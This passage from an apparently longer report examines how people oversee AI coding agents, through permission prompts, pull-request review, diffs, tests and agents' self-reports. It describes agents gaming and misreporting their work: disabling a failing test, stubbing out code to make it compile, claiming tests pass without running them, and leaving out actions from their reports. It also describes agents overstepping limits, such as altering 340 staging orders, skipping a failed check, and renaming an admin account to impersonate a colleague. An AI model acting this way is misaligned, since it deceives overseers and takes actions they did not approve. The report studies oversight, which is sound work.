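| Second test | Nothing | The line that disables it, but not the failure before it | "All payment tests pass" | The failure, then the edit that disables the test |
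| Staging database | The command, but not the crash that led to it | Nothing | "Works on the orders in staging" | The crash, the command and the number of orders altered |
| Danger to live refunds | Nothing | A hint, if the approver asks why the test is off | Nothing | Enough to work it out by connecting actions 38 and 46 |

An approver who reads the whole pull request, including the diff and the agent's self-report, still doesn't learn that the agent altered the staging database. Rejecting the pull request wouldn't restore those orders. The approver can stop the command only at the permission prompt, before seeing the finished repair or the self-report.

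### One command at a time

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked by default for the user's permission before every file write and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Under a rule like that, the 34 searches and reads in the payment example could run without a prompt, but the other 25 actions would each need the user's approval.

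An approval prompt shows the command but not the steps that led to it, and those steps often determine whether the command is right. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's internal incident log. In one, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched the jobs on a computing cluster and tried to delete the one with the most similar name. A prompt would show the job's name but not that the agent had guessed. In another, a deployment failed a preliminary check and the agent retried with an option that skips the check. The prompt would show the option but not the earlier failure.

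That article reports that users accept 93% of prompts, and a later one, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports 97%. Anthropic doesn't explain how it calculated either figure, so the difference is poor evidence that users have become less careful. It attributes the high rates to approval fatigue, meaning that people who click "approve" many times a day stop paying close attention.

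A high approval rate doesn't prove this. If only one command in 100 should be refused, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99% of prompts, and Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they look harder at plans. That may be true, but there is also more to disagree with in a plan. A user can reject a plan because they'd prefer a different approach, which is rarely a reason to reject a command to run the tests. A plan also provides context that a single command lacks, because it sets out what the agent intends to do and in what order.

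Better evidence comes from an experiment in which the right answer was always to refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

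In the formula for uncaught errors, c + (1 − c)m was therefore about 0.86. The experiment can't separate the two parts, because a tester who approved without reading and one who read the command but didn't see the danger produced the same result. The decline over a session fits the fatigue explanation, but testers who click quickly may also get through more prompts, which would make the late group more careless from the start. Testers worked in a practice environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, so developers may do better on real projects. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, because it was announcing auto mode, in which an AI classifier screens commands instead of the user. It reports that the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

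Many users had already arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that allows some shell commands in advance. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had either switched prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts off. The 97% therefore covers only the commands that still produce a prompt. In the payment example, suppose the developer clicks "don't ask again" when the agent first reads from the staging database. If that permission covers the whole database program, the later command that alters 340 orders runs without a prompt.

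Since 14 August 2026, auto mode has been the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user has chosen otherwise. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems. Someone who approves an agent's refunds one by one faces similar repetition, but the rates for Claude Code may not apply because a customer's name and an amount are easier to read than a shell command.

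### How many changes get a human review

A pull request gives the approver more to look at and usually more time, since the agent has finished and nothing happens until someone merges the change. But when Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had opened in popular GitHub projects, they found no recorded review on 61.4%. Another 22.7% had comments only from AI reviewers, and 15.9% had some visible human participation.

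Popular projects vary in how much they review, so Duma and colleagues also compared agent and human pull requests within the same projects. People took part in almost the same share of each, 30.1% of all agent pull requests and 30.8% of all human ones, but an AI reviewer was more often involved too when an agent had written the change. Among pull requests that received any review, 8.1% of those by agents were reviewed by humans alone, compared with 25.2% of those by humans.

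The content of human comments differed more. About 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests gave instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on humans' pull requests. Most other human comments fell into a category that includes both detailed criticism and remarks such as "thanks" and "looks good to me", so it doesn't measure how closely anyone read the code. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

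Duma and colleagues count any change without comments as unreviewed. They warn that a maintainer may have inspected or approved such a change silently, and their data don't distinguish these changes from ones nobody looked at. The 61.4% is therefore the share of changes with no review comments, and the share nobody inspected must be lower, perhaps much lower.

A count based on formal reviews gives a different result. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 open-source projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. A human other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the changes that bore no trace of AI. The rate for AI changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. This gap disappears when each contributor gets equal weight, which suggests that it comes from a few prolific people whose changes receive less review. For contributors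 whom the paper calls "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so agents can't account for all of the difference.

Less review can also be reasonable if the changes are easy. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests made by a human with AI closed without an explicit review. It also reports that projects approved these pull requests faster when they came from people with little ownership of the code than when they came from core members. One explanation it offers is that newcomers use AI for simple tasks.

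### When output grows faster than the number of reviewers

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of doubling their merged pull requests with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. The monthly number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

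The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while about half received a human approval without a comment throughout the period. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but roughly doubled the number they approved without comment.

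The method Duma and colleagues used for the GitHub figures would have counted many of this company's silent approvals as no review at all. A reviewer can approve a change silently after reading it carefully and finding it good, or without reading it, and neither study's data distinguish the two cases.

Reviewers at the company don't seem to have paid less attention to changes because AI wrote them. He et al. compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that AI-authored changes were about as likely as the others to get a human review. The AI-authored changes received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging. That time includes waiting, so it doesn't show that reviewers spent 20% longer reading. The fall in human review seems to have come from the rising volume of changes and the company's decision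 to send more of them through automated review, including automatic approval late in the period.

The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, and developers who submitted AI-written changes did not do a disproportionate amount of bug fixing afterwards. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But these measures miss defects that nobody has found and code that has become harder to maintain. The results also come from one company that was unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on the tools.

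Meta has described similar pressure on a much larger scale. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that significant lines per change merged by a human rose by 105.9% in a year. Changes per developer per month rose by 51% over the same period, and the paper attributes more than 80% of that increase to AI agents. If the two figures describe the same changes, each developer was producing about 3.1 times as much code for others to review as a year earlier.

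The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling, though the paper doesn't give the figures, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting. Adams and colleagues, who work at Meta, present these delays as the reason for a system that approves low-risk changes automatically, some with no human review.

Reviewers may also need more time for each change if its author can't explain it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 292 people compared their experience before and after authors began using AI. Forty-two percent said they now more often had to spend extra time working out how or why a change worked because its author hadn't explained it adequately, while 25% said this happened less often.

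### Half a million lines in 11 days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In May 2026, its creator, Jarred Sumner, moved it from the programming language Zig to Rust, mainly to prevent a class of memory errors that kept causing crashes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he did this in 11 days with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, who used one of its unreleased models, so this is a company's account of its own product. But it is unusually specific about what one engineer did and didn't check.

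The old version had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. If an engineer can carefully read 200 to 400 lines an hour, reading them all would take about 1,340 to 2,680 hours, or 33 to 67 working weeks of 40 hours. To read them in 11 eight-hour days, Sumner would have had to read about 6,100 lines an hour, or 100 a minute, and do nothing else.

Even this understates the task, because the code that needed review was the new Rust version, which had about 780,000 lines by July, and anyone checking a translation would also have to look at the original. At their peak, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. A reviewer reading 400 lines an hour would need more than three hours to read one minute's output. The agents made 6,778 commits, or saved sets of changes, an average of one every two and a half minutes, day and night.

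Sumner relied mainly on tests instead. Bun already had a large test suite written in a third language, TypeScript, so the same tests could run against both versions. The Linux suite had 60,624 tests containing almost 1.4 million assertions, which are checks that the program gives an expected result. The macOS and Windows suites were similar, with 58,850 and 57,337 tests. Sumner merged the new version only when the whole suite passed on every platform. He reports that the agents didn't skip or delete any tests, and that he checked himself that the tests were running.

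The tests came from the old version, so they gave Sumner evidence that didn't depend on the agents' account of the new one. The Rust compiler rejected code that broke its rules, and two other copies of Claude reviewed each change. Sumner himself read the guide that told the agents how to translate the code, monitored their output for most of the 11 days, and tried the finished program before merging it.

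This monitoring let him correct recurring faults. At one point, the agents were told to get the code to compile, and they replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify the workarounds. Sumner added a rule that the AI reviewers should reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped a few hours later. A mistake that happened only once in 6,778 commits would be much harder to find this way, so a test or an AI reviewer would have to catch it.

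The merge did not release the code. Bun's team then put the new version through 11 rounds of AI security review and began testing its parsers, which read files and code, with huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. By July, the parser tests had led to about 15 pull requests with fixes, which humans reviewed.

Bun was well suited to this approach because the new version was supposed to behave exactly like the old one, and the team had spent years writing tests for that behaviour. An agent that adds a new feature has no old version to match. An agent that writes letters to customers usually has no tests, and checking 5,000 letters at two minutes each would take a person 167 hours. Even for code, how much passing tests show depends on the conditions in which they ran. Checking for skipped tests, as Sumner did, would have exposed the disabled test in the payment example, but not the 340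 altered orders in the staging database.

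## What do reviewers miss when they judge a change from its diff?

A reviewer can read every changed line carefully and still approve a faulty change, because the fault may depend on something outside the diff. Suppose the shop's invoice page crashes whenever a customer collects an order in person. These orders have no postcode, so the page finds no delivery charge to add to the bill. An agent fixes the crash and adds a test:

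```diff
 # delivery.py
 def delivery_charge(postcode):
-    return CHARGES.get(postcode)
+    return CHARGES.get(postcode, 0)

 # test_delivery.py
+def test_collected_order_has_no_charge():
+    assert delivery_charge(None) == 0
```

`CHARGES` is a table of postcodes and prices. When a postcode wasn't in the table, the old line returned `None`, Python's value for "nothing", and the invoice page crashed because Python can't add `None` to a price. The new line returns zero instead. Zero is the right charge for an order that doesn't need delivery, the new test passes, and the invoice page works again.

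But the checkout page also uses this function, and the agent didn't touch it:

```python
# checkout.py
charge = delivery_charge(order.postcode)
if charge is None:
    refuse(order, "Sorry, we don't deliver there")
else:
    take_payment(order.total + charge)
```

The shop leaves postcodes it doesn't deliver to out of the table, and the checkout code relied on `None` to refuse those orders. After the change, the checkout accepts them with free delivery, so customers can pay for goods the shop can't deliver. Nothing crashes and no test fails, which makes this a silent defect.

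A reviewer could find the problem by searching for other code that calls `delivery_charge`, which takes seconds in a small project. But the diff gives the reviewer no reason to search, and in a large project a function may have hundreds of callers.

### What a diff leaves out

A diff also doesn't show what happens when the program runs. A reviewer has to infer from the code whether a new database query will take five milliseconds or five minutes, which may depend on how many rows the live database holds.

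Missing work is harder to notice because it doesn't appear in the diff. If the shop asked the agent to fix both the invoice page and the emailed receipt, and the agent fixed only the invoice page, the diff would show only a good fix to that page. A reviewer would need to know the original request to see that half of the work was missing.

The diff also doesn't show the alternatives that the agent rejected. The agent could have made the invoice page skip the delivery charge for collected orders, without changing the checkout. If it tried this first and gave up because a test failed, a reviewer would probably want to see that test.

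Finally, an agent can act on things outside the project's files, like the 340 orders that the agent in the refund example altered. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. It never restored the account's name, and a code diff from this run would have been empty.

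An agent's trajectory often contains the clue a reviewer would need. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. Most of the runs involved answering general questions, not writing code. In 72% of the runs, a message or observation in the trajectory contradicted the error before the run failed. An AI model annotated the runs, so the percentage is only a rough guide.

Reviewers of human-written code have always needed information that isn't in the diff. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2018 studies, by Pascarella and colleagues and by Spadini and colleagues, on what reviewers rely on to judge a change. This includes the reason for the change, its dependencies, its expected behaviour, the surrounding code and the tests. The paper also cites Ebert and colleagues (2021), who linked missing information to confusion, delays and extra effort.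 When a person wrote the code, the reviewer can often ask them for the missing information.

### Asking the author

If a developer had written the delivery fix, a reviewer could ask whether anything else depended on `None`. The developer might remember checking the checkout page, or might admit they hadn't thought of it, and either answer would help. Developers usually remember something about the choices they made, though they do forget, and they sometimes defend a choice with reasons they thought of afterwards.

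An agent may no longer have this information. A language model works from its context, the text that the software supplies with each request. During a task, the context includes the instructions and the results of earlier commands, although in a long task the software may replace older results with a summary. If a reviewer asks a question the next day, the software may start a new session that supplies only the code and the question. The model must then infer from the code why the function returns zero. Its explanation may be correct, but it may also describe considerations that played no part in the original run, and the reviewer can't tell which from the wording. An agent with access to the first session's log could look up what happened, though it could still misread the log.

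The reviewer can also ask the person who gave the agent its instructions, who should know what the change is for but may never have studied the code. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries about how they review pull requests written by people and those written mainly by AI. When checking non-trivial logic, 70.9% said they would ask a human author for clarification, but only 50.0% would ask the person who had prompted an AI. One respondent said that with AI-generated code "there's no author intent to appeal to".

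Review records show that reviewers still discuss code when an agent wrote it. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) analysed 278,790 conversations from 300 open-source projects, each attached to a particular block of changed code. More than 95% of the comments by AI reviewers suggested improvements or pointed out defects. Human reviewers also explained conventions and asked about context, rationale and design decisions.

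Human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion on agent-written code than on human-written code. They may have needed more rounds to get an adequate explanation. But they may have used some of the extra rounds to give the agent instructions, like those Duma and colleagues found.

### Labelling code as AI-written

Reviewers who know that an agent wrote a change might make up for the missing information by being more sceptical. Rahman and colleagues summarise an experiment in which Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking 385 developers to decide whether to accept a proposed revision to a piece of code. Only some of the revisions were correct. The experimenters gave developers different versions of the task, varying the complexity of the code and whether a label attributed the revision to a human or an AI.

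The label had no statistically supported effect on the developers' decisions, but greater complexity made them more likely to accept incorrect revisions. A developer who can't follow a revision could reasonably reject it or ask for a simpler one. Complexity had the opposite effect here, which is worrying for agent work, where a reviewer may face a lot of unfamiliar code. The results also suggest that asking agents for simpler changes would help more than labelling their code.

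Earlier experiments found that labelling code as machine-written had some effects. In Huang and colleagues (2020), 37 students accepted changes with this label slightly less often, but the label referred to an older type of automatic repair tool. Tang and colleagues (2024) told some of their 28 participants that a language model had written the code they were repairing. Those participants put more effort into some kinds of checking and performed better. But a reviewer, unlike someone repairing code, can accept it without working on it closely.

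Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, used an eye tracker to study how labelling code as AI-generated affects a reviewer's attention. Their 32 participants, from 20 software organisations, had an average of seven years' experience. Each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes per file. Humans had written all the original code before ChatGPT existed, but the researchers labelled some sections as the work of a fictional AI tool. They rotated the labels so that some participants saw a section with a label and others saw it without one.

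Participants' eyes rested longer on labelled code, by up to 60% for the more complex sections. The length of their eye movements, which the researchers used to measure thoroughness, was about the same with and without a label. Twenty of the 32 participants said they had judged labelled and unlabelled code by the same criteria, so some may not have noticed that they were spending longer on the labelled code.

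The researchers planted faults in the files but didn't score how many of them participants found, so it isn't clear whether the extra time helped. They also removed code that depended on other files, so the experiment can't show whether a label would prompt a reviewer to look for something like the shop's checkout page. It does show that reviewers use information about the maker's task when they have it. Each label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used it, either as a requirement to check the code against or as background.

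### Silent defects that passed the checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured how many defects people caught. They asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had an obvious fault that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had a silent defect that the checks didn't catch.

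Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, reopen the list of requirements and ask the agent questions. They could move on only once the code passed the checks. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality and that passing them didn't guarantee that the code was correct.

Participants found and fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. They missed the other 43, and in 34 of those cases rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect than when they had missed it. An approver who feels sure that a change is right may therefore be no more likely to have caught a silent defect.

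Few participants simply trusted the automatic checks. In 65 of the 71 tasks, they did something further to evaluate the code, but often it couldn't have exposed the defect:

| What participants did or achieved | Number of tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the compulsory check | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
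| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted test. In 23 tasks their extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the example supplied with the task or asking the agent to check its own code. In one task, the agent's code for adding up members' bills ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily expose this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Nine of the 12 people whose code had this defect fixed it. Another task was to merge overlapping classes in a timetable. The agent's code used `<=` instead of `<`, so it also merged back-to-back classes. Only one person in 12 fixed that.

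This experiment suggests a high m in the formula for uncaught errors, where m is the share of errors that a checker misses when actually judging. Participants relied on the compulsory check alone in only six tasks, so outright acceptance explains few of the 43 misses. The line between accepting and judging isn't sharp, though, because someone who asks the agent to check its own code and believes the answer has also adopted the agent's view.

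Programming skill seems to have helped. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents was not associated with better results.

Feedback may also have helped. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed. One participant said the results suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". The share of silent defects that participants fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though some of the improvement may have come from practice. They did extra checks about as often as before, but they targeted them better and interpreted the results better. Approvers at work seldom get such prompt feedback, because a silent defect may not be discovered for months.

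Professional reviewers may do better than these participants, some of whom saw the tasks as low-stakes. But the participants had advantages that many approvers lack: a complete list of requirements, the ability to run the code, and functions short enough to read in full.

### What reviewers say and what they do

Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 61.1% said they require more evidence before approving a pull request written mainly by AI, 27.6% about the same and 11.3% less. If they couldn't verify part of a change in the time available, 43.9% would block an AI's pull request until someone resolved the doubt, compared with 19.4% for a human's.

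Many also said that different evidence would convince them to approve AI-written changes than human-written ones. For human-written changes, 41.0% chose tests that covered the risky behaviour, the most common answer, and 28.5% chose their own reasoning through the critical cases. For AI-written changes, 23.8% chose tests and 55.2% chose their own reasoning. Of the 158 respondents who explained why AI changes are harder to approve, 40.5% mentioned project context, such as undocumented constraints and effects on other parts of the system, and the shop's checkout page is an example of this problem.

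These answers may exaggerate the difference. The questions about human and AI pull requests appeared together, always with the human version first, which could have encouraged respondents to draw a contrast. Respondents may also have pictured larger or riskier changes for the AI version.

An earlier survey by Rahman and colleagues, *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, has a similar weakness, but it compares eight types of change. For every type, respondents were less willing to accept a change without further explanation if AI had written it, even when it had passed its automated checks. The gap was largest for refactors, which reorganise code without altering what it does. For these, 146 respondents were less willing to accept the AI version and 21 were more willing. To approve a refactor, a reviewer needs to know that all the code depending on it still works, and most of that code isn't in the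 diff.

Open-source project records don't clearly show this strictness. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that projects merged agents' pull requests several times faster than human ones and discussed them less, even per changed line. For 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, only the developer who had invoked the agent examined the change; the comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5%.

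Review of agents' work also seems to have changed quickly. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent pull requests that projects merged had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards the rate for human pull requests, about 14%. Agarwal and colleagues warn that some of their comparisons reverse under other reasonable choices. For example, agents' pull requests look better reviewed than human ones if the developer who invoked the agent counts as an independent reviewer, but worse reviewed if that developer counts as the author.

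The survey and the records could both be accurate. The people who answered the survey may be more careful than most reviewers, and a change can merge quickly because it is easy. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes received slightly more human comments, which is consistent with stricter review, but the difference is much smaller than the survey answers would suggest. The survey is better evidence of the standard reviewers think they should apply than of how they behave with a queue of changes waiting.

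Most reviewers also start checking the agent's work late. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) found that developers did little monitoring while agents worked, though some tried to prevent problems through instructions, settings and joint planning. Developers who don't watch the agent need another source for any information the finished change leaves out.

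### Tests written by the same agent

Reviewers often look to passing tests for that evidence, but tests written by the agent may reflect its own misunderstanding. In the delivery example, the agent took `None` to mean that a customer would collect the order. It wrote code that handled collected orders correctly, then wrote a test that used a collected order. The test is correct and worth keeping, but the agent didn't know about refused addresses, so it had no reason to test one.

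An agent can also write its tests after the code and base the expected results on what the code does. If its billing code ignores refunds, the agent might record the wrong total as the correct one. The test would then pass because of the defect and fail if someone later fixed the defect.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents make 1,000 changes, that 100 are faulty, and that correct changes always pass their tests. If tests written by other people expose 70 of the faulty changes, 930 changes pass and 30 of those (3.2%) are faulty. If the agents' own tests repeat the agents' misunderstandings and expose only 10 faulty changes, 990 pass and 90 of those (9.1%) are faulty. The chance that a change was faulty was 10% before any tests ran, so a pass from the agents' own tests barely lowers it.

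In a survey of 239 practitioners, respondents were more likely to run or inspect the tests for an AI-written change than for a human-written one (65.0% compared with 52.1%), but fewer accepted tests as sufficient grounds for approving the AI-written change. Rahman and colleagues point out that their survey doesn't establish that AI-written tests are generally less reliable. Human developers also write tests that share their own mistakes, so a reviewer should be cautious about any test written by the code's author.

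A reviewer can still learn from reading an agent's tests. A test that fails on the old code and passes on the new shows that the change had an effect. The examples also show which cases the agent covered, so the reviewer can look for missing ones. A participant in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues did this with the example supplied for a task. The requirements said the code should treat capital and small letters alike. The participant noticed that the example didn't check this, tried it and found the defect.

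But this takes skill, and reviewers may overestimate theirs. Dissanayake and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kaufman and colleagues, *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*.

### When a diff is enough

Many developers would argue that most changes are small and well tested enough for an experienced reviewer to judge from the diff, and this is often true. A reviewer who sees a corrected spelling mistake on a help page doesn't need to know how the agent found it. In the experiment by Singh and colleagues, developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex, which also supports keeping changes simple.

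The size of a change alone is a poor guide, however. The delivery fix altered one line of working code, and the timetable defect that 11 of 12 people failed to fix was a single extra character. The amount of other code that depends on the changed lines matters more, as does whether the tests cover that code. If a test had already checked that the checkout refuses addresses the shop doesn't serve, the agent's fix would have failed it. The reviewer could then have judged the change safely without knowing what `None` meant to the checkout page.

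A small diff is most trustworthy when tests cover the code that depends on the change and the agent didn't write, alter or disable those tests. The agent must also have been unable to change anything outside the files, because otherwise the diff may not show everything it did.

Outside software development, an approver can read all of a two-line reply to a customer but can't run a test to check whether it contradicts the refund policy or a promise a colleague made last week.

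## How accurate are the reports agents write about their own work?

In the refund example, the agent's report did not mention that one payment test no longer ran or that the agent had altered 340 staging orders before its trial.

Omission is one of three faults a self-report can have. An agent can also claim an action that never happened, such as restoring the 340 orders when it hadn't touched them again. Or it can assert a result it never checked. If the agent had written that refunds now work in every currency without trying a refund, the claim might be true, but the approver would have no good reason to believe it.

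The approver has to check for each fault differently. They can search the log for a claimed action. For a claimed result, they have to find the action that tested it and decide whether the test was fair. Omissions are the hardest to find, because the self-report contains no clue about what to look for.

### Comparing reports with logs

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared what agents planned, did and reported in 5,851 coding sessions. Developers recorded the sessions while working on 205 real projects, and Claude Code was the agent in 83% of them.

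The researchers took up to three records from each session: the log (355,942 actions across all sessions), the agent's final message as its self-report, and its stated plan, which was anything it wrote about its next steps in prose or a task list. A language model split the prose plans and the reports into single steps and claims. Simple rules then sorted everything into six types of action: reading, writing, executing commands, using the network, organising tasks, and other.

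Next, the researchers matched claims to actions. If a claim named a file or command, a rule paired it with the first logged action that contained the name. Rules like this settled 45% of the claims, and a language model judged most of the rest. Omission is the share of logged actions that no claim matched:

omission = 1 − (logged actions that match a claim) / (all logged actions)

In the refund example, each of the agent's four claims matches one of its 59 actions, so omission is 1 − 4/59, or 0.93. Omission averaged 0.906 across the 5,115 sessions with a usable report and log, which means that self-reports mentioned an average of 9.4% of the agent's actions.

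Any summary leaves some things out. The median session had 59 actions and its report had four claims, the same as in the refund example. Few approvers would want to read about all 34 of the searches and file reads in that example. The method also limits how well a short report can score, because each claim can match only one action. With four claims and 59 actions, at most 6.8% of the actions can count as reported. If an agent ran the tests nine times and wrote "I ran the tests after every edit", eight of those runs would count as omitted.

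The formula also gives every action the same weight. Suppose the agent in the refund example had replaced one of its claims with an admission that it altered 340 orders. Omission would still be 0.93, but the report would be far more useful. About 0.3% of the logged actions were hard-to-reverse commands, such as deleting whole folders. An approver would want to know about nearly all of those, but the average doesn't show how many the agents mentioned.

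Omissions in a report are also a weak sign that the developer will later change or remove the agent's code. The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where that happened than in other sessions.

### Rebuilding the log from the report

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested how much a reader could work out from the self-report alone. They gave a language model the report, asked it to list by type the actions the report implied, and compared the list with the log.

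They scored each list with F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the listed actions that match the log, and recall is the share of the logged actions that the list includes. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 1 for a perfect list and falls when either precision or recall is low. If a reader of the refund report correctly infers two edits and four commands, precision is 100%, but recall is only 6 out of 59, or 10%, so F1 is 0.18. The average F1 in the study was 0.20, and the median was 0.14.

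If everything on the list is right, an F1 of 0.20 means the reader recovered about 11% of the actions, close to the 9.4% from the matching exercise. The paper describes this result as recovering about a fifth of the log, but F1 isn't a share of actions.

A developer might do better than the model, because the researchers told the model not to add actions that a competent agent would probably have taken. A developer would assume, for example, that the agent had read the code before editing it. But nobody could guess from the refund report that the agent had switched off a test or rewritten old orders, and those are the actions an approver most needs to know about.

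### Reports that resemble the plan

Agents often depart from their plans. In the 2,646 sessions with both a recoverable plan and a log, agents skipped an average of 28% of their planned steps. Developers were no more likely to correct the code afterwards when the agent had departed further from its plan, so these departures weren't a sign of bad work.

It could still make the self-report misleading if the agent describes the plan instead of what it did. To test this, the researchers calculated two scores:

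divergence = 1 − (share of planned steps that appear in the log, in order)

repair = (share of reported steps that appear in the plan, in order) − (share of reported steps that appear in the log, in order)

Suppose an agent plans to read some code, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits the code twice, never runs the tests, and reports that it edited the code and that the tests pass. Two of the three planned steps appear in the log, so divergence is 0.33. Both reported steps appear in the plan but only one appears in the log, so repair is 1 − 0.5, or 0.5. A positive repair score means that the report resembles the plan more than the work.

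In the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median repair score was zero, so reports didn't generally favour the plan. But they favoured it more as the work diverged further from the plan, with the repair score rising by an average of 0.77 between no divergence and complete divergence.

Part of that rise follows from the definitions. If every planned step appears in the log in order, any sequence the report shares with the plan must also be in the log, so repair can't be above zero. The more the work diverges from the plan, the higher repair can be. The researchers adjusted for the lengths of the plan, log and report, but this doesn't remove the constraint. The drift in individual sessions is real on this measure, but the overall relationship probably exaggerates how strongly agents fall back on their plans.

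An agent's drift from its plan matters most when a person has approved that plan, as Claude Code users often do. A report that matches the plan will look right to that person, even if the agent did something else.

### "All tests pass"

In one session, an agent reported "All tests pass" without running the tests. The log contains twelve actions, each either a file read or a text search through the test files. The tests may well have passed if someone had run them, but the agent couldn't have known that from anything in the session.

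In another session, an agent reported that it had pushed its changes to the project's shared copy. Its log contains no push and ends with commands that display the state of the files. Other agents gave exact counts, such as 39 modified files or 62 new tests, where the log shows only a handful of edits. A single command can change many files, so these counts could be right, but a reviewer can't confirm them from the log.

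Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried to measure how often this happens. They had the language model that matched claims to actions also decide whether the log supported each claim. A human coder then judged 99 of the same claims without seeing the model's verdicts. The model accepted 67% of the claims, but the human coder accepted only 36%. Agreement was poor, with a kappa of 0.185, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

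The automated count of false claims therefore failed its validation and isn't usable as a rate, and the researchers draw no conclusions from it. The hand-coded figure isn't a rate either, because they chose the 99 claims to cover the model's different verdicts, not to represent all reports. When they first allowed "partial" as an answer, 77% of the hand-coded verdicts were partial, so many claims may not be clearly true or false.

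This problem undermines the omission figure less, because a model that accepts claims too readily will match too many actions to the report and so count too few omissions.

All of these sessions involved coding. The researchers looked for similar records of other work, but one large collection they examined stored only the agents' actions and screen positions, not their prose. The proportion of checkable claims could be quite different in other work. Payment records can confirm an agent's report that it refunded a customer, for example, but its report that the customer accepted the explanation may be checkable only against the conversation.

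### Comparing descriptions with the diff

In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) compared the descriptions of 23,247 pull requests by five agents with their code changes. They found that 406 descriptions (1.7%) were badly inconsistent with the code, a figure that looks much more reassuring.

They gave each pull request a score between 0 and 1:

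score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

Scope measures whether the description's length suits the amount of changed code. File types measures whether the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests or documentation, are among those that changed. Task type measures whether the wording suits the kind of task, such as fixing a bug. The researchers counted any score below 0.61 as badly inconsistent because that threshold best matched their own judgements of 600 pull requests.

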